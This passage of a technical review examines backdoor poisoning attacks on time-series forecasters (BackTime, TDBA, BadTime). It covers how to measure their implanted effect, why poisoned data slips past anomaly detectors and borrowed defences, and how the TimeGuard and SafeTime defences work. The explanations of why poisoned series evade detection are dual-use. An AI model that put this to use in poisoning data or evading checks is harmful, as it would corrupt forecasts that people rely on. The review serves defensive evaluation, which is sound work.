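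In the table above, this rule correctly rejects the top row and accepts the middle one. But it also accepts the bottom row, where a clean model made an ordinary mistake. To correct for such cases, the researchers remove the trigger from the same test windows, run the same model again and count how often its forecast still lies closer to the target. Then

implanted effect = success rate with the trigger − success rate without it

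This control can't show whether the response to the trigger came from the poison, because some triggers also change the forecasts of clean models. So the researchers also give the trigger to a model of the same type trained on the clean series. If that model responds as strongly as the poisoned one, the attacker could have got the same result without poisoning the training data.

The success rate also has a weakness, because it doesn't measure how far a forecast moves past the halfway point between the true future and the target pattern. A forecast that matches the pattern exactly and one that is only slightly closer to it than to the true future each count as one success, so attack error is still useful alongside the success rate.

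All of these measures except clean error require the trigger and the target pattern. A researcher who planted the backdoor has them, but the owner of a suspicious model normally doesn't.

### BackTime and TDBA measured again

Obioma and colleagues poisoned the Weather, Electricity and three PEMS datasets with each attack, using the standard injection rates and 12-step forecasts. They then trained six forecasters (FEDformer, Autoformer, TimesNet, Informer, PatchTST and iTransformer) from scratch on each poisoned dataset, three times each with different random starting points. The table gives success rates averaged over all six models.

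| Dataset | BackTime, with trigger | BackTime, without | BackTime, effect | TDBA, with trigger | TDBA, without | TDBA, effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 0.787 | 0.182 | 0.605 | 0.614 | 0.373 | 0.241 |
| PEMS04 | 0.707 | 0.206 | 0.501 | 0.533 | 0.337 | 0.196 |
| PEMS08 | 0.746 | 0.217 | 0.529 | 0.546 | 0.360 | 0.186 |
| Weather | 0.880 | 0.123 | 0.757 | 0.645 | 0.395 | 0.250 |
| Electricity | 0.854 | 0.028 | 0.826 | 0.363 | 0.311 | 0.052 |
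| All, poisoned training data | 0.795 | 0.151 | 0.644 | 0.540 | 0.355 | 0.185 |
| All, clean training data | 0.230 | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.489 | 0.282 | 0.207 |

BackTime plants a backdoor. Its trigger had more than five times as much effect on the poisoned models as on the clean ones. Informer was the exception, with an average effect of 0.11, compared with an average of 0.75 across the other five models.

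TDBA's success rate of 0.540 overstates the strength of the attack, because about two-thirds of those successes also occur without the trigger. The remaining effect of 0.185 is slightly smaller than the 0.207 measured on clean models. Results varied far too little between training runs for a rerun to produce a strong effect. On Electricity, where BackTime did best, TDBA's trigger made almost no difference.

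### What TDBA's weak effect means

On average, TDBA's trigger worked about as well on a model trained on clean data as on a poisoned one. In these tests, it therefore behaved more like an adversarial example than a backdoor. An attacker who could write the trigger into the live input would have gained little by also poisoning the training data.

The poison did have some influence, since the success rate was higher in poisoned models than in clean ones, by 0.051 with the trigger present and by 0.073 without it. The poisoned models had evidently learned to forecast something like the target pattern more often whether or not the trigger was present, whereas a backdoor is supposed to affect forecasts only when it is.

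A further comparison makes the result less damaging to TDBA. The researchers also trained models on series that kept the triggers but had estimates of ordinary values as the training targets for the attacked channels. The effect then fell to 0.022. Models that see the trigger followed by normal readings learn to ignore it, so the planted patterns at least preserve a response that would otherwise disappear. Whether an effect of 0.185 counts as an implanted backdoor depends on whether it is compared with the effect in these models or in models trained on clean data.

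The effect also varies between models, which the averages don't show. TDBA's effect was 0.28 in Autoformer, 0.08 in TimesNet and 0.02 in Informer. Clean models vary too. TDBA's trigger had an effect of 0.648 on a FEDformer trained on clean Weather data with squared error, far above the attack's average on any poisoned dataset. Judging a particular model therefore requires comparing it with a clean model of the same type, trained with the same loss.

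### Why TDBA looked stronger in its own tests

Liu and colleagues found that TDBA beat BackTime on PEMS03, with an attack error of 17.2 for TDBA's graph-network version against 22.0 for BackTime. Obioma and colleagues later found the reverse, with errors of 21.4 for TDBA and 17.5 for BackTime.

Both results can be correct, because the two groups tested the attacks on different tasks. The earlier tests put BackTime at a disadvantage by using random delays, whereas Obioma and colleagues tested it on the task it was designed for, with the pattern immediately after the trigger. Obioma and colleagues also used the same 107 channels on PEMS03 for every event instead of drawing new ones each time. The earlier study used three types of forecaster and the later one six, including Informer, which is hardly affected by either attack.

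The original tests also include no model trained on clean data, so a reader can't tell how close to the target an unaffected forecast would have been. The later study provides a rough baseline. On PEMS03, forecasts from models trained on repaired data were 39.1 vehicles from BackTime's target and 27.8 from TDBA's, so TDBA's target was easier to approach from the start. Compared with these models, BackTime's poison reduced the distance by 55% and TDBA's by 23%.

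Raw errors on the Weather dataset are hard to compare across studies. TDBA's attack error was below 4 in its own tests and 51.0 in the later tests. Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of channels. An error of 4 would be small for air pressure, which is around 1,000 millibars, but very large for rainfall in millimetres. Obioma and colleagues attacked a fixed set of six channels, so a few with large values could dominate the average.

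### Why BackTime looked weak on long forecasts

In the comparison by Xiang and colleagues, BackTime barely worked at 96 steps, with an average attack error only 7% below that of clean models. In 14 of the 42 combinations of dataset and model, the poisoned model's forecasts were further from the target than a clean model's. At 12 steps on PEMS03, BackTime had halved the distance to the target.

The longer forecast is an obvious explanation, but other conditions changed too. Xiang and colleagues attacked one channel instead of 30% of them, which removes the joint movement across channels that seems to help BackTime. That change alone greatly weakened BackTime in the 12-step tests on PEMS03. The target pattern was also 52 steps long instead of seven, and BadTime's attacker controlled the victim's training, which BackTime wasn't designed to exploit.

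Their attack error compares the last 44 of the 96 steps with the true future, which makes every attack look weaker but doesn't explain why BackTime barely improves on the clean model. With TimesNet on ETTh1, the attack errors were 0.781 for the clean model, 0.750 for BackTime and 0.336 for BadTime. If each model's error on the last 44 steps were 0.42, about the usual clean error, those steps would add 0.19 to every figure. The errors on the 52 steps of the pattern alone would then be about 1.09, 1.03 and 0.26. BackTime's improvement over the clean model would still be only 5%, while BadTime's would grow from 57% to 76%.

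Xiang and colleagues also tested the clean models without any trigger, so the difference in results between a clean and an attacked model includes any effect the trigger has on a model with no backdoor. This matters for BadTime because its trigger starts out as real readings that preceded something like the target pattern, so even a clean model might forecast the pattern from them. This effect is unlikely to account for most of BadTime's success, since changing only the training loss made the attack much weaker, but testing the trigger on clean models would show how much it contributes.

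The comparison is good evidence that BackTime does poorly when it attacks one channel of a long forecast. An experiment would have to vary the horizon while keeping the number of channels fixed to show that forecast length is the reason.

### When a defence only appears to work

A successful defence should raise the attack error, because triggered forecasts no longer follow the target pattern. But the attack error can also rise because the model has become worse at forecasting everything. Nguyen and colleagues call such cases "false wins".

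Obioma and colleagues tested their own defence, TimeGuard, which trains only on the parts of the data it classifies as reliable. Against TDBA on Electricity, TimeGuard raised the average attack error by 13%, from 1,688 to 1,906, and the clean error by 14%, from 416 to 473. The model became less accurate, but the attack success rate stayed at 0.363.

To penalise such cases, Nguyen and colleagues combine both errors into a forecasting defence effectiveness rating, or FDER. It uses the relative changes

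r_A = 1 − (attack error before / attack error after)

r_C = 1 − (clean error before / clean error after)

where "before" refers to the backdoored model without the defence. Negative values count as zero, and

FDER = (r_A − r_C + 1) / 2

A score of 0.5 means no net benefit, and values nearer 1 are better. For example, TimeGuard changed the average attack error of BackTime on PEMS03 from 14.201 to 39.303 and the clean error from 17.607 to 18.048. This gives

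r_A = 1 − 14.201 / 39.303 = 0.639

r_C = 1 − 17.607 / 18.048 = 0.024

FDER = (0.639 − 0.024 + 1) / 2 = 0.807

The published score is 0.808, presumably because the researchers calculated it for each of three models and averaged the results. Applying the same formula to the Electricity figures gives 0.497, which correctly indicates that the defence achieved nothing.

However, FDER keeps improving as the attack error rises, even when the forecast has moved far from the true future. Against a fixed random trigger on PEMS03, TimeGuard raised the attack error from 17.8 to 104.7 and scored 0.868. On the same dataset, the forecasts of Lin and colleagues' clean models were about 36 vehicles from the target and 17 from the true future, so the target and the true future should be at most 53 apart on average. If the two tests are comparable, a forecast 105 from the target must be at least 52 from the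 true future, about three times the clean models' error. The trigger apparently no longer produced the attacker's pattern but still made the forecast much less accurate, which might be enough for an attacker who only wants disruption.

Xiang and colleagues avoid this problem to some extent by measuring a defence against a clean model:

removal rate = (attack error after defence − attack error before) / (clean model's attack error − attack error before)

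If a backdoored model has an attack error of 0.336 and a clean model has one of 0.781, a defence that raises the backdoored model's error to 0.559 has closed half the gap, a removal rate of about 50%. A rate well above 100% suggests that something else has gone wrong. A general loss of accuracy can inflate the rate even below 100%, so the rate needs to be reported with the model's error on clean data.

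### Reading a reported result

For an attack:

- Look for the success rate without the trigger. A high rate with the trigger means little if the forecasts often land near the target anyway.
- Check what the same trigger does to a clean-trained model of the same type. Some studies test their clean models only on ordinary inputs.
- Compare attack errors only when the dataset, attacked channels and target pattern are the same, and check which steps of the forecast they cover.
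- Check whether the rival attacks were built for the task in the test, and whether any attacker controlled the victim's training.

For a defence:

- Read the change in clean error together with the change in attack error. If both rise by about the same percentage, the defence has probably done nothing.
- Expect the attack error to end up near that of a clean model. If it is far higher, find out how accurate the triggered forecasts are.
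- Check how large the implanted effect was before the defence, since removing a backdoor that was barely there is not much of an achievement.

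## Why poisoned data and models pass ordinary checks

A team that doesn't know the trigger or the target pattern can still look at the data, run an anomaly detector over it, test the model on held-out data and try defences designed for classifiers. In published tests, most of these checks missed the poison or left most of the backdoor in place.

### Looking at the raw series

A few altered readings in a traffic record are much harder to notice than a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign. Lin and colleagues argue that human judgement is an unreliable test of stealth because reading a time series often takes specialist knowledge, such as financial expertise for share prices. They used anomaly detectors instead, so their results don't show how well an expert would spot the changes.

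The amount of data also makes inspection by eye slow. The training part of PEMS03 covers about 55 days and 358 detectors, or some 19,500 daily curves. Looking at each for five seconds would take 27 hours. Many curves would contain bumps with ordinary causes, such as a crash, a lane closure or a faulty detector. The reviewer would have no true readings to compare with the poisoned ones, because the attacker has overwritten them. An owner who kept an untouched copy of the data could find every change the attacker made by subtracting one version from the other.

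Checking the average of all traffic detectors might expose the poisoning better than checking each detector separately, because BackTime's standard attack alters 30% of the channels (here, detectors) at the same moment. In the traffic example, the target pattern raises an altered detector's count by about 14 vehicles, which would raise the overall average by about 4. If each detector's count fluctuated randomly and independently by about 20 vehicles, the average would fluctuate by only about 1. Real fluctuations are partly shared between roads, so the attack would stand out less than this. The stealth tests of BackTime, TDBA and BadTime don't include this check.

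### What GDN and USAD measure

The two detectors in these tests, GDN and USAD, are neural networks that learn the normal behaviour of a series from clean data and give high scores to departures from it.

GDN (graph deviation network) learns which channels tend to move together. It predicts each channel's next reading from the recent readings of related channels. It then adjusts each prediction error for the usual size of errors in that channel, and uses the largest adjusted error as the score for the time step.

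USAD compresses a short window of all the channels and then reconstructs it. Windows unlike the training data are reconstructed poorly and receive high anomaly scores. USAD trains two reconstruction networks against each other, which makes it more sensitive to small deviations from the training data.

Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance with the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen altered step scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

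### Detector results for BackTime and TDBA

Lin and colleagues trained two detectors, USAD and GDN, on the clean test part of each dataset and ran them on the training part that BackTime had poisoned. USAD's AUC was between 0.50 and 0.54 on all five datasets. GDN's was 0.53 or 0.54 on four of them and 0.645 on Weather.

They also report F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of altered steps that raise an alarm. USAD scored 0 on four datasets, so it flagged none of the altered steps. GDN scored about 0.50 on four datasets, which is little evidence that it can detect altered steps, because a detector that flagged every step would also score 0.50 if a third of them were altered.

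The test favoured the defender because the detectors were trained on data known to be clean. An owner who has only the poisoned series would have to train the detector on it, and the detector would then learn the planted events as normal behaviour, since they can occupy up to a third of an attacked channel's record.

Liu and colleagues ran USAD in the same way on three traffic datasets. Its AUC was between 0.49 and 0.53 for TDBA and between 0.53 and 0.57 for BackTime. But they counted only the steps with triggers as anomalies and treated the target patterns as normal. The target pattern is longer than the trigger, so correctly flagging it would have lowered a detector's AUC. These figures are therefore weak evidence that TDBA's poison as a whole is hard to find.

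### Detector results for BadTime

Xiang and colleagues trained the same detectors on clean data from before the test period and tested them on both BackTime and BadTime. As a control, they added a shift of three standard deviations at the positions of BadTime's trigger. They also measured how many altered cases each detector flagged with its threshold set to give false alarms on 5% of the clean data. Each cell in the table gives USAD's result, then GDN's. The results for the two attacks are averaged over six forecasters.

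| Dataset | BackTime, AUC | BackTime, flagged | BadTime, AUC | BadTime, flagged | Control, AUC | Control, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.64 / 0.60 | 10% / 5% | 0.51 / 0.50 | 5% / 5% | 0.88 / 0.98 | 38% / 86% |
| ETTh2 | 0.70 / 0.80 | 9% / 6% | 0.48 / 0.54 | 5% / 5% | 0.94 / 1.00 | 46% / 100% |
| ETTm1 | 0.63 / 0.64 | 11% / 13% | 0.58 / 0.51 | 8% / 5% | 0.76 / 0.74 | 25% / 27% |
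| ETTm2 | 0.43 / 0.64 | 5% / 3% | 0.44 / 0.63 | 5% / 4% | 0.92 / 1.00 | 45% / 100% |
| Weather | 0.54 / 0.58 | 6% / 5% | 0.54 / 0.56 | 6% / 5% | 0.63 / 0.91 | 21% / 67% |
| Exchange | 0.46 / 0.59 | 0% / 0% | 0.49 / 0.51 | 6% / 6% | 0.84 / 0.94 | 57% / 4% |

BackTime was easier to detect here than in its original tests, with AUCs of 0.60 to 0.80 on ETTh1, ETTh2 and ETTm1. One likely reason is that the target pattern was 52 steps long instead of seven. The longer pattern can't fully explain the difference, because GDN's AUC on Weather was lower than in the original tests.

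Yet few alarms went off. On ETTh2, GDN had an AUC of 0.80 but flagged only 6% of the steps BackTime altered. Most of those steps evidently scored higher than typical clean data but lower than its highest-scoring 5%. A looser threshold would catch more altered steps but also raise more false alarms. On 15-minute data, a 5% false alarm rate already means about five false alarms a day. An owner with a trusted stretch of data might do better to compare its average score with that of the suspect data, although a change of season could also shift the average.

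The detectors flagged no more than 8% of BadTime's trigger on any dataset. In the control, they could find cruder changes, but USAD missed more than half of the shifts of three standard deviations on five of the six datasets.

The detectors checked BackTime's triggers and target patterns, but only BadTime's triggers. This difference follows from the threat models, since BadTime's attacker edits the training windows on an outside platform and the victim never sees them. The results show that BadTime's trigger is hard to notice in live data, but not that its poisoned training windows would pass inspection.

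### Odd readings and repeated ones

The detectors GDN and USAD score each moment by how far it departs from normal data. BackTime's standard poison on PEMS03 consists of about 470 events with nearly the same shape, none of which has to look strange by itself. They are suspicious because the same small movement is followed by the same values hundreds of times, and neither detector counts repetitions.

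Poisoned data can be abnormally regular. Nguyen and colleagues compared windows of the Weather data with the most similar other windows in the same channel. In the channels that BackTime had attacked, the poisoned windows were unusually close to their nearest neighbours, so a detector that treats familiar data as safe is poorly suited to finding them.

### Testing the model on held-out data

A held-out test without the trigger can reveal poisoning only if the poisoning has made the model less accurate on clean data. In Lin and colleagues' tests, error on clean data rose by 6% on PEMS03 and 2% on PEMS08, but fell by 7% on PEMS04, 9% on ETTm1 and 34% on Weather. Poisoning is unlikely to improve a model, so the falls probably reflect variation between training runs.

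The choice of forecaster also affects error on clean data more than the poison does. On clean PEMS03 data, an unpoisoned FEDformer had an error of 15.78 and an unpoisoned TimesNet had 20.00. BackTime raised FEDformer's error to 16.34, still much lower than that of the unpoisoned TimesNet. Xiang and colleagues found that BadTime raised no model's error on clean data by more than 0.05 standard deviations.

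Poisoning sometimes raises a model's error on clean data substantially. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, TSMixer's clean error on ETTh2 was 0.874 when it was trained on unpoisoned data and 1.021 when it was trained on data poisoned by BackTime. But the owner of the poisoned data would see only the 1.021, and wouldn't know that a better model was possible unless other people had published results for the same dataset.

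The attacker may also have altered the record before the owner split it into training and test data. The test data would then contain planted events too. A backdoored model predicts their target patterns well, so its test error could look lower than it should.

### Thirteen defences from classification

Nguyen and colleagues adapted thirteen defences designed for classifiers. Three remove suspicious examples before training, three change the training itself, four repair a finished model and three inspect inputs while the model is in use. The tests used three datasets (PEMS03, Weather and ETTm1), three forecasting models (SimpleTM, FEDformer and TimesNet) and four attacks (BackTime and three with simpler triggers). The researchers kept each defence's procedure where they could, mainly replacing classification accuracy with forecasting error, and tried several settings for many of the defences.

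The table gives the results against BackTime on PEMS03 for the ten methods that act before, during or after training. An FDER score of 0.5 means no net benefit.

| Defence | What it does | Clean error | Attack error | FDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.6 | 14.2 | – |
| Spectral | Removes windows that produce outlying values inside the network | 18.7 | 15.2 | 0.539 |
| TED | Removes windows whose similarity to others changes oddly from layer to layer | 18.6 | 14.0 | 0.495 |
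| TED++ | Refines TED's measure of similarity | 18.6 | 14.5 | 0.513 |
| IMS | Imitates the unknown trigger and masks the parts of the network that respond | 18.4 | 14.4 | 0.509 |
| ABL | Finds windows the model learns unusually fast and makes it unlearn them | 18.8 | 14.5 | 0.509 |
| ESTI | Separates windows by training loss and isolates the suspects | 19.2 | 15.9 | 0.532 |
| Fine-tuning | Continues training on clean data | 18.9 | 18.2 | 0.594 |
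| NAD | Fine-tunes with guidance from a second fine-tuned model | 18.6 | 18.2 | 0.600 |
| Fine-pruning | Removes units that clean data rarely activates, then fine-tunes | 18.7 | 19.7 | 0.623 |
| PDB | Plants a harmless backdoor of the defender's own to override the attacker's | 19.0 | 22.4 | 0.639 |

The first six methods in the table barely changed the attack error. The other four helped, but the clean models' forecasts in Lin and colleagues' tests were about 36 from the target. Measured roughly against that figure, fine-tuning closed about a fifth of the gap between the poisoned and clean models, and PDB closed nearly two-fifths.

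The four better methods also need training data that the defender knows to be clean. Fine-tuning, for example, used 5% of the training windows, or nearly 800 on PEMS03. It can also weaken BadTime's backdoor, to an extent that depends on how much clean data the owner has. The test gave PDB a further advantage by assuming that the defender knew the length of the attacker's trigger. Nguyen and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and note that PDB does substantially worse without it.

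Results were similar on the other datasets. Against BackTime on Weather and ETTm1, the filters (Spectral, TED and TED++) scored between 0.49 and 0.54, while the four methods with clean data scored between 0.58 and 0.83.

The filters sometimes worked against a simpler attack. With FEDformer on Weather, TED++ raised the attack error of a fixed random trigger from 13.4 to 45.2 and barely changed the clean error. Against BackTime in the same setting, TED++ raised the attack error only from 8.0 to 8.1.

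### Dilution across channels

Nguyen and colleagues attribute part of this failure to the filters judging each window as a whole, when attackers usually alter only some of its channels. On PEMS03, a poisoned window has 107 altered channels and 251 ordinary ones. If the poison raised each altered channel's anomaly score by 10, the window's average score would rise by only about 3, which ordinary differences between busy and quiet hours could easily hide.

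IMS has to imitate the trigger without knowing which channels contain it, so it searches all of them at once. The attacked channels supply only a small part of the signal that guides the search, and the imitated trigger spreads into unattacked channels.

The best evidence for dilution comes from TimeGuard, the researchers' own defence, which checks each channel separately. When they changed it to check whole windows, its FDER against BackTime fell from 0.808 to 0.507, no better than the borrowed filters.

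Besides dilution, the lack of classes in forecasting data probably contributed to the filters' failure. Spectral and TED compare examples within one class, such as all the pictures labeled "stop sign". For forecasting windows, the researchers instead used 5, 10 or 20 groups sorted by similarity, but these groups may not separate poisoned windows from clean ones well. Poisoning every channel would show how much dilution contributes, but the study reports that test only for PDB and TimeGuard.

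### Poisoned windows reach the same loss

Researchers have found that classifiers learn poisoned examples first, because a trigger is an easy shortcut to the attacker's label. For a while, these examples have conspicuously low training loss. A defender using Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) collects them and trains the model to forget them.

In forecasting, this difference disappears almost at once. Nguyen and colleagues tracked the losses on poisoned and clean windows while training FEDformer on Weather data poisoned by BackTime. The losses converged within the first few epochs (passes through the training data). They averaged the losses over the attacked channels only, so unattacked channels couldn't have diluted the difference. ABL and ESTI, which both depend on the loss, had an average FDER of 0.497 on PEMS03 against BackTime and the fixed random trigger.

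One explanation is that a forecaster has no easy label to learn. It has to produce the right values at each step, and it can reach a low error on many ordinary windows as quickly as on poisoned ones. Because windows overlap, twelve per event require the model to predict an event that hasn't begun. These should have a high loss, so the poison produces hard examples as well as easy ones. The published loss curves cover one forecaster and one dataset, so the speed of convergence may differ for other models and data.

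### Checks while the model is in use

An owner can also leave the model alone and try to recognise triggered inputs as they arrive. Nguyen and colleagues adapted three methods for this:

- STRIP mixes the input with 100 clean windows, one at a time. If the forecast varies unusually little, a trigger may be controlling it.
- TeCo damages the input in four ways, for example by adding noise or smoothing it, and checks whether the forecast is equally sensitive to all of them.
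- IBD-PSC changes the scale of some values inside the network to make several variants of the model. It flags inputs whose forecasts stay unusually consistent across the variants.

The table gives each method's AUC against BackTime, averaged over three forecasters, and the time needed for 200 inputs on PEMS03. The same 200 inputs took 2.5 seconds without a check.

| Method | PEMS03 | Weather | ETTm1 | Time for 200 inputs |
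|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.501 | 0.497 | 0.477 | 278 seconds |
| TeCo | 0.478 | 0.547 | 0.524 | 38 seconds |
| IBD-PSC | 0.486 | 0.390 | 0.486 | 10 seconds |

None of the three did much better than chance. TeCo was the best, with an average AUC of 0.551 across BackTime and the fixed random trigger.

Some results were far below chance. With SimpleTM on Weather, IBD-PSC had an AUC of 0.047 against the fixed random trigger. It separated triggered from clean inputs almost perfectly but swapped the labels, because the triggered forecasts were less consistent than the clean ones. Reversing the rule would have raised the AUC to 0.953. With TimesNet on the same data, however, the original rule had an AUC of 0.573, so reversing it would have done worse than chance. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can't know which way to apply the rule.

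The checks made forecasting from 4 to more than 100 times slower. Nguyen and colleagues consider this impractical for real-time systems, but the delay hardly matters for traffic readings that arrive every five minutes, since even STRIP took only about 1.4 seconds per input. For that kind of data, the checks' poor accuracy is a more serious objection.

### Which difficulties are inherent in forecasting

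Some of these problems would remain even with better tools. A forecast can take any value, so a defender can't test each possible output in turn, as some defences for classifiers do. Nguyen and colleagues left such methods out of their study for this reason. Because windows overlap, there is no clean division between poisoned and ordinary examples. Trusted data is also hard to obtain, because nobody can remeasure last year's traffic, and vouching for an old record takes expertise.

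An attacker can also choose a trigger and a target pattern that resemble common natural movements. A single poisoned event might then be impossible to distinguish from real data with any tool. A held-out test can't reveal a backdoor if the trigger is missing from the test data, and this is true of all models, not just forecasting models.

Other failures come from using tools built for other tasks. Forecasting does not require a defence to judge all the channels together, or an anomaly detector to ignore repetition. None of the thirteen borrowed methods considers the order of the readings in time. Several also depend on the network's internal values, which differ greatly between a model that works with frequencies, such as FEDformer, and one that treats each channel separately, such as PatchTST. A defence can avoid that problem by comparing the readings themselves.

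Loss-based methods fall in between. Training loss is a poor guide in forecasting because outputs are continuous and windows overlap, but defenders don't have to rely on it alone.

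## Cleaning the data before or during training

Researchers have built two defences specifically for forecasting models, and neither needs data known to be clean. During training, TimeGuard (Nguyen et al., ICML 2026) leaves out the parts of the data that look unreliable. SafeTime, a later defence by Obioma et al., identifies channels that seem to contain planted future values and replaces those values with estimates before training.

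### How TimeGuard selects its training data

BackTime's standard attack leaves 70% of the channels in a poisoned window untouched, so discarding the whole window would waste good data. With TimeGuard, the defender decides separately about each unit (one channel of one window). PEMS03 has 358 channels with about 15,700 training windows each, or about 5.6 million units.

Leaving out a unit removes its error from the training loss:

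loss = (sum of the errors on trusted units) / (number of trusted units)

The model still receives the full history of every channel, including the triggers, but the loss no longer trains it to forecast the planted target pattern in an excluded unit.

Training starts from a small pool of units that pass two tests. For the backward test, the defender trains a second model of the same type as the forecaster to reconstruct the past from the future, which it receives in reverse order. The attacker chose the trigger to produce the target pattern, not to be recoverable from it, so poisoned windows should be harder to reconstruct. In each channel, the defender keeps the 20% of windows with the lowest reconstruction error.

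A weakness in this reasoning is that BackTime's triggers are nearly identical from event to event, so a backward model could eventually learn which trigger precedes the pattern. Nguyen and colleagues train the backward model for only 10 epochs, partly to keep it from fitting the poisoned windows.

The neighbour test checks whether a window has suspiciously close matches elsewhere in the same channel. As the kernel bound suggests, a successful poison tends to produce many similar windows. The defender compares two windows by the correlation r between their readings, and the distance between them is 1 − r. Readings near the boundary between history and future count most. With a 12-step history and steps numbered from 0, the weight of step τ is

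w(τ) = exp(−(τ − 12)² / 8)

The first future step has a weight of 1, steps two places away have 0.61 and steps four places away have 0.14. The test therefore gives the most weight to the last few readings before the forecast period and the first few within it, where BackTime puts the trigger and the start of the target pattern.

The defender scores each window by its average distance from its 20 or 32 nearest neighbours and keeps the 20% of windows with the highest scores. On PEMS03, a poisoned window has hundreds of near-copies at other events, so its score should be close to 0.

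Only units that pass both tests enter the first pool. If the tests were independent, 4% of the units would pass both, or about 630 windows per channel on PEMS03.

### How the trusted pool grows

The forecaster trains on this first pool for 10 epochs. For the next 90 epochs, the defender selects a new pool each epoch, steadily increasing its size from 20% to 50% of the units.

Suppose the pool should now contain 40% of a channel's 15,700 windows, or 6,280. The defender first selects one and a half times that number, the 9,420 windows with the most distant neighbours, and then admits the 6,280 of these that the forecaster currently predicts best. The defender measures distances only to windows outside the pool, because the poison should become concentrated there as more clean windows move into the pool.

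Low training loss alone would not reliably identify clean windows, because forecasters soon predict poisoned windows as accurately as clean ones. Filtering by neighbour distance first removes many of the repeated windows, and selecting for low loss then favours windows that fit what the model has already learned.

At least half of the units stay outside the pool in each epoch. Excluding them doesn't reduce accuracy much on traffic data, probably because neighbouring windows overlap so heavily that the excluded windows add little new information.

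### TimeGuard's results

TimeGuard raised BackTime's average attack error on PEMS03 from 14.2 to 39.3 across FEDformer, SimpleTM and TimesNet. Lin and colleagues' clean models had an attack error of about 36, so the triggered forecasts no longer followed the target pattern. The clean error rose only from 17.6 to 18.0. PDB, the best of the thirteen borrowed defences in this test, raised the attack error only to 22.4, and it needed clean data.

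TimeGuard also worked well on Weather, where the attack error rose from 15.9 to 66.5 with almost no change in clean error. It did worse on ETTm1, where the attack error rose from 0.805 to 1.443 but the clean error also rose by 14%, from 1.114 to 1.268. According to the paper's abstract, TimeGuard keeps clean performance within 5%, which is true of the averages on PEMS03 but not of the ETTm1 result. Its FDER on ETTm1 was 0.652, almost the same as PDB's 0.648.

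An owner who doesn't know whether a series is poisoned also needs to know how the defence affects forecast error when there is no attack. On clean PEMS03 data, TimeGuard raised the average error by 1.8%. FEDformer's error rose by 6.5%, while TimesNet's fell by 2%.

TimeGuard made training on PEMS03 take 1.6 times as long. On a larger traffic dataset with 2,352 channels, training took 3.5 times as long, and SimpleTM's error on clean data rose by 22%. TimeGuard adds no delay once the model is in use.

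### Which parts of TimeGuard matter

Nguyen and colleagues removed the parts of the defence in turn and repeated the BackTime test on PEMS03.

| Version of TimeGuard | Clean error | Attack error | FDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0 | 39.3 | 0.808 |
| No backward test | 18.6 | 39.6 | 0.796 |
| No neighbour test for the first pool | 18.4 | 38.3 | 0.795 |
| Neither test for the first pool | 18.3 | 38.6 | 0.799 |
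| Pool grows by training loss alone | 20.1 | 22.9 | 0.586 |
| Decisions about whole windows | 19.1 | 14.9 | 0.507 |

The paper calls the two opening tests critical, but removing both hardly changed the result. The neighbour distances are still used as the pool grows, so later selection can apparently make up for a poor start. A defender wanting a simpler version could try leaving out the backward model first, which would also cut training time by about a tenth.

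Most of the defence's effect comes from using neighbour distances and deciding separately for each channel. When data was added to the pool based on training loss alone, FEDformer's forecasts followed the target pattern more closely than they did without any defence, with an attack error of 9.5 compared with 10.8.

### Looking for planted futures

TimeGuard reduces the influence of poisoned windows but does not identify which channels an attacker has changed. SafeTime identifies those channels without prior information about what the trigger looks like.

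It relies on Proposition 1, which implies that the model can learn a backdoor only if the planted futures share some departure from normal behaviour. Each poisoning event therefore adds another copy of that departure for the defender to find.

Natural data also contains repeated patterns. In the Electricity dataset, the correlation between a stretch of readings and those at the same time the next day was up to 0.98. A search for repetition alone would mostly find daily patterns in electricity use, such as those at breakfast, during office hours and at the evening peak.

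SafeTime distinguishes planted patterns from daily ones by comparing each suspicious moment with the same time of day on other days. A daily pattern should appear at both times, while a planted pattern should be much stronger at the moments the attacker chose.

Suppose the defender has found four moments when a traffic detector gave unusual readings. The defender uses the average shape of the readings around those moments as a template and scores how well each stretch of readings matches it, from −1 to 1. The table compares a planted rise with an ordinary morning rush.

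| Pattern | Match at the four moments | Match at the same times on other days | Difference between the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted rise at 10:05, 14:30, 11:20 and 20:15 | 0.96, 0.93, 0.95, 0.92 | 0.05, −0.10, 0.12, 0.01 | 0.94 − 0.02 = 0.92 |
| Morning rush at about 07:00 | 0.95, 0.92, 0.94, 0.91 | 0.91, 0.93, 0.90, 0.94 | 0.93 − 0.92 = 0.01 |

Both patterns repeat almost perfectly, but only the planted one stands out from other days. To judge whether a difference is large, the defender moves the four moments to random days 200 times, keeping their times of day the same, and measures how much the average match varies. If the standard deviation of the average match is 0.08 for the planted rise, the rise's score is 0.92 / 0.08 = 11.5. For the morning rush, the standard deviation is 0.03 and the score is 0.3.

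The comparison days come from the same untrusted series, so they may contain poison too. In the standard BackTime and TDBA attacks, 50% to 72% of the shifted stretches overlapped another poisoning event in the same channel. The overlap makes the planted pattern stand out less, so the test is more likely to miss poison than it would be with clean comparison days.

### Finding the attacked channels

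In practice, the defender doesn't know which moments or channels to examine, so Obioma and colleagues begin by grouping channels that an attacker might have poisoned together. Some groups contain channels that normally rise and fall together. Others contain channels that normally have little in common but reach extreme values at the same moments.

1. In each group, find the moments when the channels move together unusually strongly for that time of day.
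2. Average the readings around those moments to make a template, and compare every channel in the series with it, using other days as the reference.
3. When testing a member of the group, rebuild the template without that channel. Otherwise the channel would partly be matching itself.
4. Compare the scores with those of channels outside the group, and flag only the channels that stand out clearly.
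5. Test each remaining channel against its own history, in case the attacker poisoned only one.

The required score rises with the number of comparisons, because some of the thousands of comparisons will produce high scores by chance. With 358 channels and 20 groups, a channel must score about 5.3 standard deviations above the typical channel.

The defender then rechecks each flagged channel by using a linear model to predict it from unflagged channels and looking for the repeated pattern in the prediction errors. If the pattern has disappeared, it probably reflected activity across the whole road network or power grid, and the defender usually removes the flag. This check can also flag channels that the earlier tests missed.

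The comparisons with other channels in step 4 mainly prevent false alarms. In the main tests, SafeTime wrongly flagged 124 channels in the poisoned series with them and 965 without them. Most of the correct flags came from the group tests. Without those tests, SafeTime found 915 attacked channels instead of 2,759.

### Replacing the planted futures

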